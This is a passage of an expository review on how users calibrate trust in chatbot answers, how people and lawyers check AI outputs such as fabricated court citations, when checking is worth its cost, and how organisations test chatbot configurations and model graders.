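When people do notice errors, they can become too cautious. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Each player saw 60 questions about invented facts, so they couldn't look up the answers. A simulated AI answered each question and stated how confident it was. Players decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

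The simulated AI was normally right about 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, however, it answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with 70% to 100% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% for players who never saw these errors.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect on bets, and five had the largest effect. In the last 20 questions, players who had seen five errors could again tell the AI's good answers from bad ones almost as well as players who had seen none (90% correct, compared with 92%). But they hadn't regained the confidence to act on their judgment. They still bet 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8, and earned less as a result.

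The bets also reflect how sure players were of their own judgement, so they don't measure trust in the AI alone. Players learned about every error immediately, but in ordinary use people can miss errors. They might become too wary of a chatbot on subjects where they have caught a mistake, and keep trusting it too much on subjects where they can't spot one.

### Dependence and self-confidence

There is some evidence that people who rely on generative AI a lot are worse at noticing its errors, even though they have more chances to learn its weaknesses. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 338 students and 563 online workers rated their trust in hospital discharge instructions rewritten by GPT-4o. The rewritten version was either accurate or contained deliberate errors. Participants saw it next to the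 original, so they could find the errors by comparing the two texts, even without medical knowledge.

On average, people trusted the accurate versions more, but the gap was smaller for those who reported a stronger habit of depending on AI. In the second experiment, accuracy raised trust by 0.20 points on a five-point scale for someone with average dependence, and each extra point of dependence reduced this gap by 0.46. By that estimate, someone whose dependence was about 0.4 points above average would trust both versions equally. Bolding the important passages made no clear difference.

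Ahmed and colleagues call this habit "learned dependency", but they measured it with a questionnaire instead of inducing it in the experiment. People who are less critical to begin with may use AI more. The first experiment's questionnaires also didn't separate dependence from trust properly, although longer ones in the second experiment separated them better. The results therefore show that people who rely on AI more are also less careful, but not whether heavy use is the cause.

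Using a system can also change how people see their own abilities. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. The available advice was a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed one key step. In the second study, they randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive advice, and those participants became more confident in both the system and themselves. People who chose to get or use the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss key information.

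No one told participants what the plans were missing, and a long, plausible plan probably felt like a success. Users who become more confident each time this happens may see less reason to look for missing steps in the next plan.

### Looking for faults on purpose

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to test a chatbot by looking for problematic or unfair responses. Over 551 conversations, they often failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found problems. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to report a problem.

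According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as their own test of the chatbot, and judged it reliable if it passed. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a bomb and still have subtler biases that these questions wouldn't reveal.

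Finding no faults is some evidence that a chatbot is reliable, but how much depends on how likely the user's questions were to reveal one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious fault, and their questions would reveal such a fault 30% of the time. If they find nothing, their estimate should fall only to 41% (0.35 divided by 0.85). If their questions would reveal it 90% of the time, their estimate should fall to 9%. Most people have no way of knowing which detection rate is closer to their own.

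Trusting a chatbot more after finding a problem can be reasonable if the participant expected something much worse. But the result makes it doubtful that a few minutes of informal testing will correct people who trust a chatbot too much.

### Do people calibrate or not?

There is good evidence that people can learn from experience which answers to trust. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people changed how often they followed the advisor after only four conversations with feedback. Players in the betting game learned to use the AI's stated confidence, and most people comparing health texts trusted the accurate ones more. In each case, though, participants had either the correct answers or a reliable text to compare with.

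The evidence that people fail to match their trust to the reliability of answers comes mostly from settings without feedback, and everyday use is often closer to those settings than to ones with feedback. The experiments on advisors probably exaggerate the problem, because participants knew very little about the questions and couldn't learn from agreement. People who use a chatbot in their own field may do better. None of these experiments followed people through months of normal use, so it isn't clear how much occasional feedback would help.

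A programmer who runs each piece of generated code gets feedback similar to that in these experiments, at least on errors that stop the program from working. A customer who asks the refund chatbot one question a year doesn't get that kind of feedback, and may never find out that the chatbot was wrong to say the shop wouldn't take the shoes back.

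## How do users and professionals check outputs, and what do they miss?

A customer who can't judge the refund chatbot's answer can still look up the shop's policy or ring and ask, but may not do so even if they doubt the answer. Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies of AI advice often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

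Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly says that sale shoes are refundable. One customer doubts the answer but is in a hurry and buys the shoes anyway. Another doubts it and shops elsewhere without checking the policy. This avoids the error, but the customer would have rejected a correct answer too. A third, who checks every answer out of habit, finds last year's policy on an old page of the website, sees that it allowed refunds, and buys the shoes feeling more confident.

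Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compare measure how much people rely on AI, but only six examine whether people verify its outputs and two examine scepticism. When a warning makes people accept fewer wrong answers, it is therefore often unclear whether they checked more or just became more reluctant to accept any answer.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by researchers from Google and the Ad Council. Of those surveyed, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked outputs at least some of the time, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

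These figures probably overstate how much people check AI outputs. Questions about AI mistakes came just before those about checking, which may have encouraged people to present themselves as careful. Some respondents also counted reading an output for grammar or tone as checking it. Only a quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with another source, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

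People said they checked when the subject mattered, when an error would embarrass them, or when they had caught mistakes before. Those who didn't check said their tasks were unimportant, they trusted the system, or an extra step defeated the purpose of using it. One person checked at first but stopped after coming to trust the answers. That would be sensible if the early checks were good, but someone who had missed errors would also have come to trust the answers.

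Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of these, 187 used language models. In this group, 38% said they always verified outputs, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Yet some who claimed to verify everything also said they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. They may not have considered that a summary could contain a false statement.

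Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on outputs without verifying them. This is compatible with the American figure of 75%, because the same person can check some outputs and not others. Asking people whether they ever check, or ever fail to, reveals little about the share of outputs they verify.

In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked answers that looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Blanchard and colleagues call this output-based scepticism, since something in the answer triggers it. Category-based scepticism comes from knowing that a type of content, such as a citation or a policy rule, is often wrong or has serious consequences when wrong. Someone who checks every citation can therefore catch errors that look normal, which someone who checks only suspicious answers will miss.

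### What people do

For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using language models for half an hour on tasks from their own work. The participants didn't know until afterwards that the study was about verification, so they had less reason to check outputs just because they were being watched.

Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. For example, one saw that a summary had named the wrong version of a model and decided that this didn't affect the point. That may have been reasonable, though an error in one detail is some evidence that there are others.

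When participants already knew a paper, they checked its summary selectively, because something clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. They therefore checked more when they could spot errors unaided than when they depended entirely on the model.

Many postponed verification until they needed the information for a thesis or article. This saves them from checking ideas they later drop, but it only works if they remember which claims are unchecked. A false claim can also influence what they read in the meantime.

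A participant could stop checking after a single good result. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotes before, searched the source for one of the model's quotations and found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The participant counted this as correct and didn't check the next two quotations. One success is weak evidence about the rest, because even if half of a model's quotations were wrong, a single check would still find a correct one half the time.

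Other participants checked and still went wrong. One asked the model three times for sources on a new research area and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another discarded a paper because a label wrongly described it as a systematic review. Some searched a source for the model's wording and found nothing, because the model had paraphrased. Titles also misled people, because a title could match the words of the request even when the paper did not support the claim.

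A study of sixteen people can't show how common any of this is, and most of them used GPT-4o, which is now old. But participants in larger experiments also did little checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the imaginary system Theta, most participants never opened a link to a source. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that the researchers had made to give plausible false information. Those who relied most heavily on the model copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly and sometimes hesitated over false information but accepted it without checking.

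### Citations in court

Failures to check are unusually visible in law because judges often describe them in published decisions. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material by November 2026. This count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

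Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the database contained 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from the whole of 2025. Lawyers also use AI more, so the increase doesn't show that they have become more careless. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated text, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

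The true number of filings with false material is probably much higher than 2,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find in legal databases. Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected as well as confirmed ones.

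The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer US$1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, though he granted part of the motion.

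The clerk's check had succeeded, and it gave the lawyer a strong reason to doubt anything else the chatbot wrote for the brief. But he treated the chatbot's corrections as verification. Asking the same system again doesn't check its output against another source, and the second draft also contained false quotations. He told the court he had believed the output was accurate.

According to The Straits Times, Charlotin's database shows that time pressure is one reason lawyers don't check AI-generated citations. Judge Scott Schlegel, a member of an American Bar Association task force on AI, thinks too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits. False citations are also hard to spot by reading, because legal citations all follow the same easily imitated format and no lawyer knows every past case. Charlotin concludes that the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it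 up. Specialised legal tools appear to be more reliable than general chatbots, but lawyers still need to check the citations they produce.

Looking up a case only catches some of the errors. Legal Reader reports an analysis by LawDistrict, an online legal service, of 3,609 errors in court filings:

| Type of error | Share | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 53% | Looking it up in a court database |
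| The case exists, but the filing misrepresents it | 26% | Reading the decision |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Searching the text of the decision |

A lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed nearly half of these errors. The true share of misrepresented cases may be higher, because an opponent or judge has to read the decision to notice one, while anyone who looks for a missing case can easily tell that it doesn't exist. Hicks adds that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which checking citations wouldn't necessarily reveal.

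### Medical advice

The 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' comparison include medical students and members of the public, but no practising doctors. One is a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Only some saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The warning made no clear difference to how often students took ChatGPT's advice.

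Doctors might rely on wrong advice less than students do, because they have seen more patients and can recognise an unlikely diagnosis. But they might also have less time to check the advice. The trial with students can't show how doctors would respond, and it tested the effect of a warning, not the effect of wrong advice compared with no advice.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe a much larger trial by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public considered ten medical scenarios. They had to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

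| | Relevant condition identified | Appropriate care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models alone named a relevant condition in almost every case, so gaps in their knowledge can't be the main reason for the low scores. The problem arose in the exchange between person and model, for example when people left out symptoms or didn't act on a correct suggestion. The three models are now old, but a hospital that tested only a chatbot's accuracy on its own would still risk overestimating how much it helps patients.

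### Office work

Outside law and medicine, errors are less likely to appear in a public record, so much of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Producing a draft with AI was usually less work than getting it into a state the business could defend to a client, which the researchers call release work.

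A sales manager said that an answer might seem correct while its source links led to missing pages. The manager then had to find real sources in case a client asked where the claim came from. A law firm librarian consulted the official Gazette and the government printers to check whether legislation had changed. The head of research and development at a printing and design business let AI help with analysis but did not let it make any financial decisions.

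Some participants gave the same request to several chatbots and compared the answers, including a financial consultant who used three. Disagreement is a useful warning, because at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models trained on much of the same text can repeat the same mistake.

Checking was hardest outside a person's own field. One participant was pleased that AI had made it possible to contribute to a proposal on an unfamiliar subject, but a trainer in the power sector warned against this because people can't review work in an area they don't know. These accounts are from 2023 and cover what people remembered doing, so they can't show how many errors reached clients. The accounts also show that the time AI saves on a draft can be a poor measure of the time saved overall. The financial consultant said that two-hour tasks now took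 40 minutes at most. If that didn't include checking, 80 minutes of checking would cancel the gain.

In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that AI could do well and others beyond its ability. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that even experts may struggle to recognise where AI performs poorly. A task that is easy for AI can look much like one that is hard for it. Models have since become far more capable, so the tasks that were beyond them in 2023 are a poor guide to what is beyond them now. A consultant's own sense of what AI can do can also go out of date.

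### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can verify everything, and checking a joke for a birthday card would be a waste of time. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *c* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on the error, and *K* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With one, it falls to *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, but the person also pays *K*. The check is worthwhile if

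*e* × *c* × *L* > *K*

Suppose a customer is about to spend $400 on boots in a sale and would lose all of it if the chatbot is wrong about refunds. If there is a 5% chance of an error and ringing the shop would reveal it 80% of the time, the call is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $400, or $16. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, a ten-minute call costs $5, so it is worth making, but a trip to the shop that costs $20 is not.

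The quality of the check matters as much as the chance of error:

| Chance of error | Value of a check that catches 80% of errors | Value of a check that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.20 | $0.40 |
| 5% | $16 | $2 |
| 20% | $64 | $8 |

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure might belong in the last column. This check is quick, but it does not catch an error that the chatbot repeats every time, and it can do harm if it makes the customer more confident in a wrong answer.

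The formula leaves out the risk that a check will lead someone to reject a right answer. If the customer's call had a 2% chance of doing this when the chatbot was right, and missing the sale would cost $100, the value of calling would fall by $1.90, to $14.10. The reduction is small here, but it is larger when most answers are right and the check is unreliable.

Under the rule, almost every legal citation is worth checking. Suppose one citation in a hundred is invented, a database search always reveals it, and the only loss is a $1,000 fine. The search is worth $10, or two minutes of work for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. It is worth far more if it also prevents damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case. People representing themselves may find the search harder and slower, which is one reason free tools for searching court records are useful.

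The person who decides whether to check an output may not bear the whole loss from an error. According to The Straits Times, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that false citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. A lawyer who considers only the risk to their own practice will therefore check less than is best for everyone involved. Sanctions can reduce this shortfall.

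Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw researchers weigh the effort of checking an AI output against the importance of the claim. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants was more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Checking answers that seem illogical helps only if the person doesn't assume that an answer is correct because it seems logical.

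Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 30 of the wrong answers and 50 of the 900 right ones look odd. The error rate is then 37.5% among the 80 odd answers and 7.6% among the other 920. With the same $400 loss per error and the same check that catches 80% of errors, checking a normal-looking answer saves about $24 on average, so a $5 call to the shop is worthwhile even for those answers. A customer who called only about odd answers would miss 70 of the 100 errors.

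### When the chance of error is unknown

Most users can't fill in the first number in the formula. Some of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey asked for it, wanting to know how frequently AI is wrong and which categories of answer are more reliable. Without this information, a person can turn the formula around and work out how high the chance of error would have to be for a check to pay:

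*e* > *K* / (*c* × *L*)

A check that costs $10, catches 80% of errors and prevents a $400 loss for each error caught breaks even when the chatbot is wrong about 3.1% of the time. The customer doesn't need to know whether the error rate is 5% or 20%, because the check saves money in both cases. The exact rate matters only when it could plausibly be above or below 3.1%.

For a repeated task, someone can start by checking every answer and recording the results. If *n* answers in a row pass a check that catches every error, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*. A person would need 96 such answers to be reasonably confident that the rate is under 3.1%, or 120 if the check catches only 80% of errors. The researcher described earlier was satisfied after checking only one quotation. Early checks also help the person decide whether to check later answers, a benefit the formula doesn't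 include.

Few individuals will ask a chatbot 120 similar questions and record the results, but a shop or law firm with many users could do it once for all of them. It makes sense to assume a fairly high error rate for a single important question about an unfamiliar subject, because an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than acting on a serious mistake.

### Warnings and disclaimers

A general warning is easy to add, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is weak. A warning didn't change how often the medical students took ChatGPT's advice, and a warning icon made no difference in Liao and Sundar's experiment with the health assistant. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers didn't change users' trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment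 in which telling people in advance about AI's unreliability made them more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by the false claims it produced.

People may already know that AI makes mistakes. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked being told so and preferred reminders to double-check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check them. The survey didn't test whether either kind of message led to more checking.

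*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three aids for judging AI advice in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, a third saw it with the model's low-probability words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

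The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer:

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three aids reduced overreliance. Highlighting and implied answers also seem to have increased underreliance, although on these questions the drop in following correct advice could have been due to chance. The trade-off was clearer with the jars. Implying the number instead of stating it reduced the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%.

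Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. If it were right in 90 of 100 cases where it disagreed with the user, and people reacted as they did to the highlighting, they would reject about 13 more right answers and only about two more wrong ones. The same highlighting could be a good idea for a system that was wrong most of the time or whose errors were very harmful.

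The disclaimer looks best, though on thin evidence, because people followed right advice more and wrong advice less. This improvement appeared only on the logic questions, and it was one of 36 comparisons with the unchanged advice, about two of which would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. None of the aids clearly improved people's final answers. Participants weren't allowed to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could at most have made them think again. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

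On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. Someone who has just made a mistake may therefore feel less need to check than someone who hasn't.

### Forced checks and training

Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said their employers required them to verify every response. Under such a rule, people don't have to decide when to check, but they can comply without finding errors. The Kenyan law firm's librarian had a defined job and an authoritative source to consult, which should catch more errors than having writers tick a box before they send a draft.

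The Louisiana case shows how even a good check by a second person can fail. The clerk checked the first draft, but the lawyer filed a different one. A required check needs to cover the final version, including anything AI has changed since the last review.

Interfaces can slow people down, for example by making them answer a question before they see the AI's advice. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from Bo and colleagues' experiment that this can reduce reliance without making people better at telling good advice from bad. All the participants in that experiment first answered on their own, and many still accepted wrong advice.

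Training seems more promising when it teaches people where a system fails. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, short descriptions of an AI system's typical errors helped people detect them in three kinds of task. The shop could similarly tell customers that its refund chatbot often gets sale items wrong but is dependable about return addresses. Customers could then phone only with questions about sales. Someone would first have to test the chatbot on both subjects, and the advice would be useful only while those results held.

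## How can an organisation test a configuration before relying on it?

The shop can test its refund chatbot better than any customer can, because it knows the policy and can ask as many questions as it likes. Interviews with people who build products on language models suggest that many organisations still rely largely on manual testing and intuition.

### What teams do

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their products ranged from a healthcare speech system to a creative writing assistant, and most relied on models from outside providers. The researchers sorted their work into ten practices. Four are ways of running a test:

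- informal "vibe checks", where someone tries the system and judges it by feel (12 of the 19);
- feedback from users (17);
- review by experts, such as lawyers checking legal answers (15);
- automated tests (13).

Three more practices concern the design of tests, such as deciding what to measure. The last three are organisational and include agreeing on what a test is for and persuading managers to pay for it. Automated tests often disappointed people, and one participant called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their own product.

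In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) found similar habits at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey. Of those who answered the questions about language models, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said teams chose their metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently. Fewer than 3% of the people invited took part, so these figures may not represent the company. Interviewees also described arguments about what counts as a bug, and engineers who expected every test to pass, as they would with ordinary software.

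Van der Maden and colleagues call their main finding the results-actionability gap: 17 of the 19 practitioners collected results but struggled to turn them into improvements. When a woman found one chatbot patronising, the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, persona or reply length. Another participant asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support an answer), and nobody would say.

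A refund chatbot could give a wrong deadline because it retrieved last year's policy, because the model misread the current one, or because an instruction to be brief made it leave out a condition. An error rate of 12% wouldn't show which of these caused the errors.

### Is informal judgement good enough?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on manual testing is a necessary adaptation to language models, whereas earlier research treated it as a problem that better metrics would solve. Public benchmarks can't cover each company's particular task, many tasks have no single right answer, and a person who reads a reply can often describe faults that a score doesn't reveal. In one user test, the user was delighted with an unexpected response that engineers took for a bug.

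*From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of "vibe-testing" by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), gives this argument some support. It surveyed 51 mostly technical users, of whom 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The researchers then rewrote coding problems to suit imaginary users and had AI graders choose between two models' answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the tailored ones. When they rewrote the problems without tailoring them to the user, the figure was 8%. A company that tests with someone else's tasks may therefore choose the wrong model, although real beginners might judge differently from the AI graders.

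The same result shows why one person's informal test may be useless to a colleague with different tasks. Itzhak and colleagues also point out that informal tests are hard to compare or reproduce. These tests are usually small, too. If a chatbot is wrong 6% of the time, someone who tries ten questions has a 54% chance of seeing no errors. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people can trust a chatbot more after a session spent looking for its faults.

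Van der Maden and colleagues relied on interviews with practitioners and didn't compare the faults found by vibe checks with those found by structured tests. The interviews therefore show that informal judgement is useful, but not that it is necessary. It seems best suited to discovering what can go wrong, while measuring how often it does requires a larger and more consistent test. The two methods work well together. One participant wrote down what he disliked about a system's outputs and turned his notes into explicit criteria, a habit the researchers encourage.

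### Building the test

The first step is to collect tasks from real work. Before launch, the shop can draw 300 questions at random from customers' emails and calls. In the Microsoft survey, 42.1% of respondents said that test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, which language models often wrote. Invented questions may be tidier than the ones customers ask. The shop can also add rare but serious cases, such as a customer with a faulty pram, but should score these separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

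Staff should define an error before anyone sees the chatbot's replies. For each question, they can note what an acceptable reply must and must not contain. They also need to decide whether leaving out a condition is an error, and whether passing the customer to a member of staff is acceptable. Two people can then mark the same 50 replies separately and use their disagreements to clarify the definition. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues held a meeting about definitions and realised that the designers and engineers had been talking about different things.

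If the test compares two versions, the organisation should remove the labels and shuffle the replies before marking starts, as the EBU did with its four assistants. Otherwise, a marker who worked on the new prompt may mark its replies more generously.

The shop should run each question several times and in several wordings, since both can change whether a reply is correct. But running 100 questions five times can be less informative than running 500 different questions. The imaginary chatbot A gives the same result each time a question is repeated, so the four extra runs add nothing to what the shop knows about its error rate. Chatbot B's errors fall at random, so the 500 runs are as informative as 500 different questions. Most systems probably fall somewhere in between, so the calculations below count questions, with one marked reply to each.

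Finally, the shop should set aside some questions that it doesn't use while improving the chatbot. It could try out prompts on 100 of the 300 and save the other 200 for the final test. Suppose it instead tried 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and each prompt had a true error rate of 6%, with independent errors. The prompts would average 12 errors each, but the luckiest would typically make about six. The shop would choose that prompt and report an error rate of 3%, but the rate on new questions would be about 6%. The same problem arises if the shop keeps using the saved questions to choose between prompts.

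### Finding the part that caused an error

To deal with the results-actionability gap, van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one part of the system at a time, measuring the effect, and recording whether the change stays. Suppose the chatbot gives 24 wrong replies, and staff put the correct policy page into the prompt by hand, changing nothing else. If 18 of the replies become right, retrieval is probably the main problem, and the shop can try new instructions or another model on the other six. It should also rerun the 24 questions on the original setup, because some replies will improve by chance.

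Saving the retrieved documents with each test reply makes this quicker. If the right page was missing, staff know where to look first.

Changing one part at a time can miss improvements that depend on two parts together. Imagine these error rates:

| | Old search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 12% | 11% |
| New instructions | 11% | 4% |

A team that tried each change alone, saw little benefit and reversed it would never find the version with a 4% error rate. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five parts with two versions each make 32 configurations. It makes sense to test single changes first, and then combinations only where one part clearly affects another, as the search results affect which material the instructions are applied to.

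### How many questions are enough?

A configuration that answers all 100 test questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 3%, according to the 3/*n* rule for checks that find no errors. At that rate, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

When a test does find errors, the shop can calculate a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. With *n* questions, an observed error rate of *p* and *z* = 1.96, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

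[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Errors | Questions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 6 | 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 24 | 800 | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.4% |

If the shop accepts an error rate of up to 5%, six errors in 200 don't show whether the configuration meets that limit. It would need three or fewer for the whole interval to lie below 5%. Asking four times as many questions only halves the width of the interval, so a very precise estimate may not be worth the extra testing.

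These calculations assume that future customers will ask similar questions. They don't allow for a new product range, a change of policy, or markers who overlook errors.

### Comparing two prompts

Suppose the shop tries prompts A and B on the same 200 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 176 | 4 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

Prompt A makes 20 errors and prompt B makes 12. B fixes 12 of A's errors but introduces four new ones. The other 184 questions don't help show which prompt is better, because on each one both prompts were right or both were wrong.

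If the prompts were equally good, each of the 16 remaining questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance that 16 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820)/2^16, or about 0.08. This is the *p*-value of the exact paired test. Equally good prompts would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, which does not mean there is an 8% chance that the prompts are equally good.

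By the usual standard of 0.05, the shop hasn't shown that B is better. A split of 13 to 3 would have given a p-value of 0.02, and with twice as many questions, a split of 24 to 8 would give 0.007. But the shop has to use one prompt or the other, and if they cost the same, B is still the better choice on this evidence. Staff should read the four new errors first. If A's errors mostly sent customers to the wrong web page and B's new errors are promises of refunds that the shop won't pay, B could be worse despite making fewer errors.

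### Model graders

To mark 10,000 replies, the shop can give each one to a model grader, along with the refund policy and the definition of an error. In the Microsoft survey, 50.6% had used a language model to evaluate outputs and 47.3% had found it useful, yet 65.6% agreed that such evaluations were unreliable. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams use model graders for tasks that an ordinary program would have done better, such as checking code syntax. The shop could similarly use a simple program to check whether the number of days in a reply matches the policy.

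Graders that choose between two answers can favour one because of its position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this bias can reach 10 to 15 percentage points. It suggests showing the grader each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Position bias isn't a concern when the grader marks one answer at a time.

Evidence on whether graders prefer longer answers is mixed. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 graders showed almost no such preference on one test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five graders favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The two studies measured the bias differently, and the first warns against generalising from its result. An organisation whose new prompt makes replies longer should therefore test its own grader for this bias.

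Graders can also favour their own answers, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found in models that mark answers about images. Using a grader from a different family of models is a simple precaution. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both people and model graders. It also lists a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is right.

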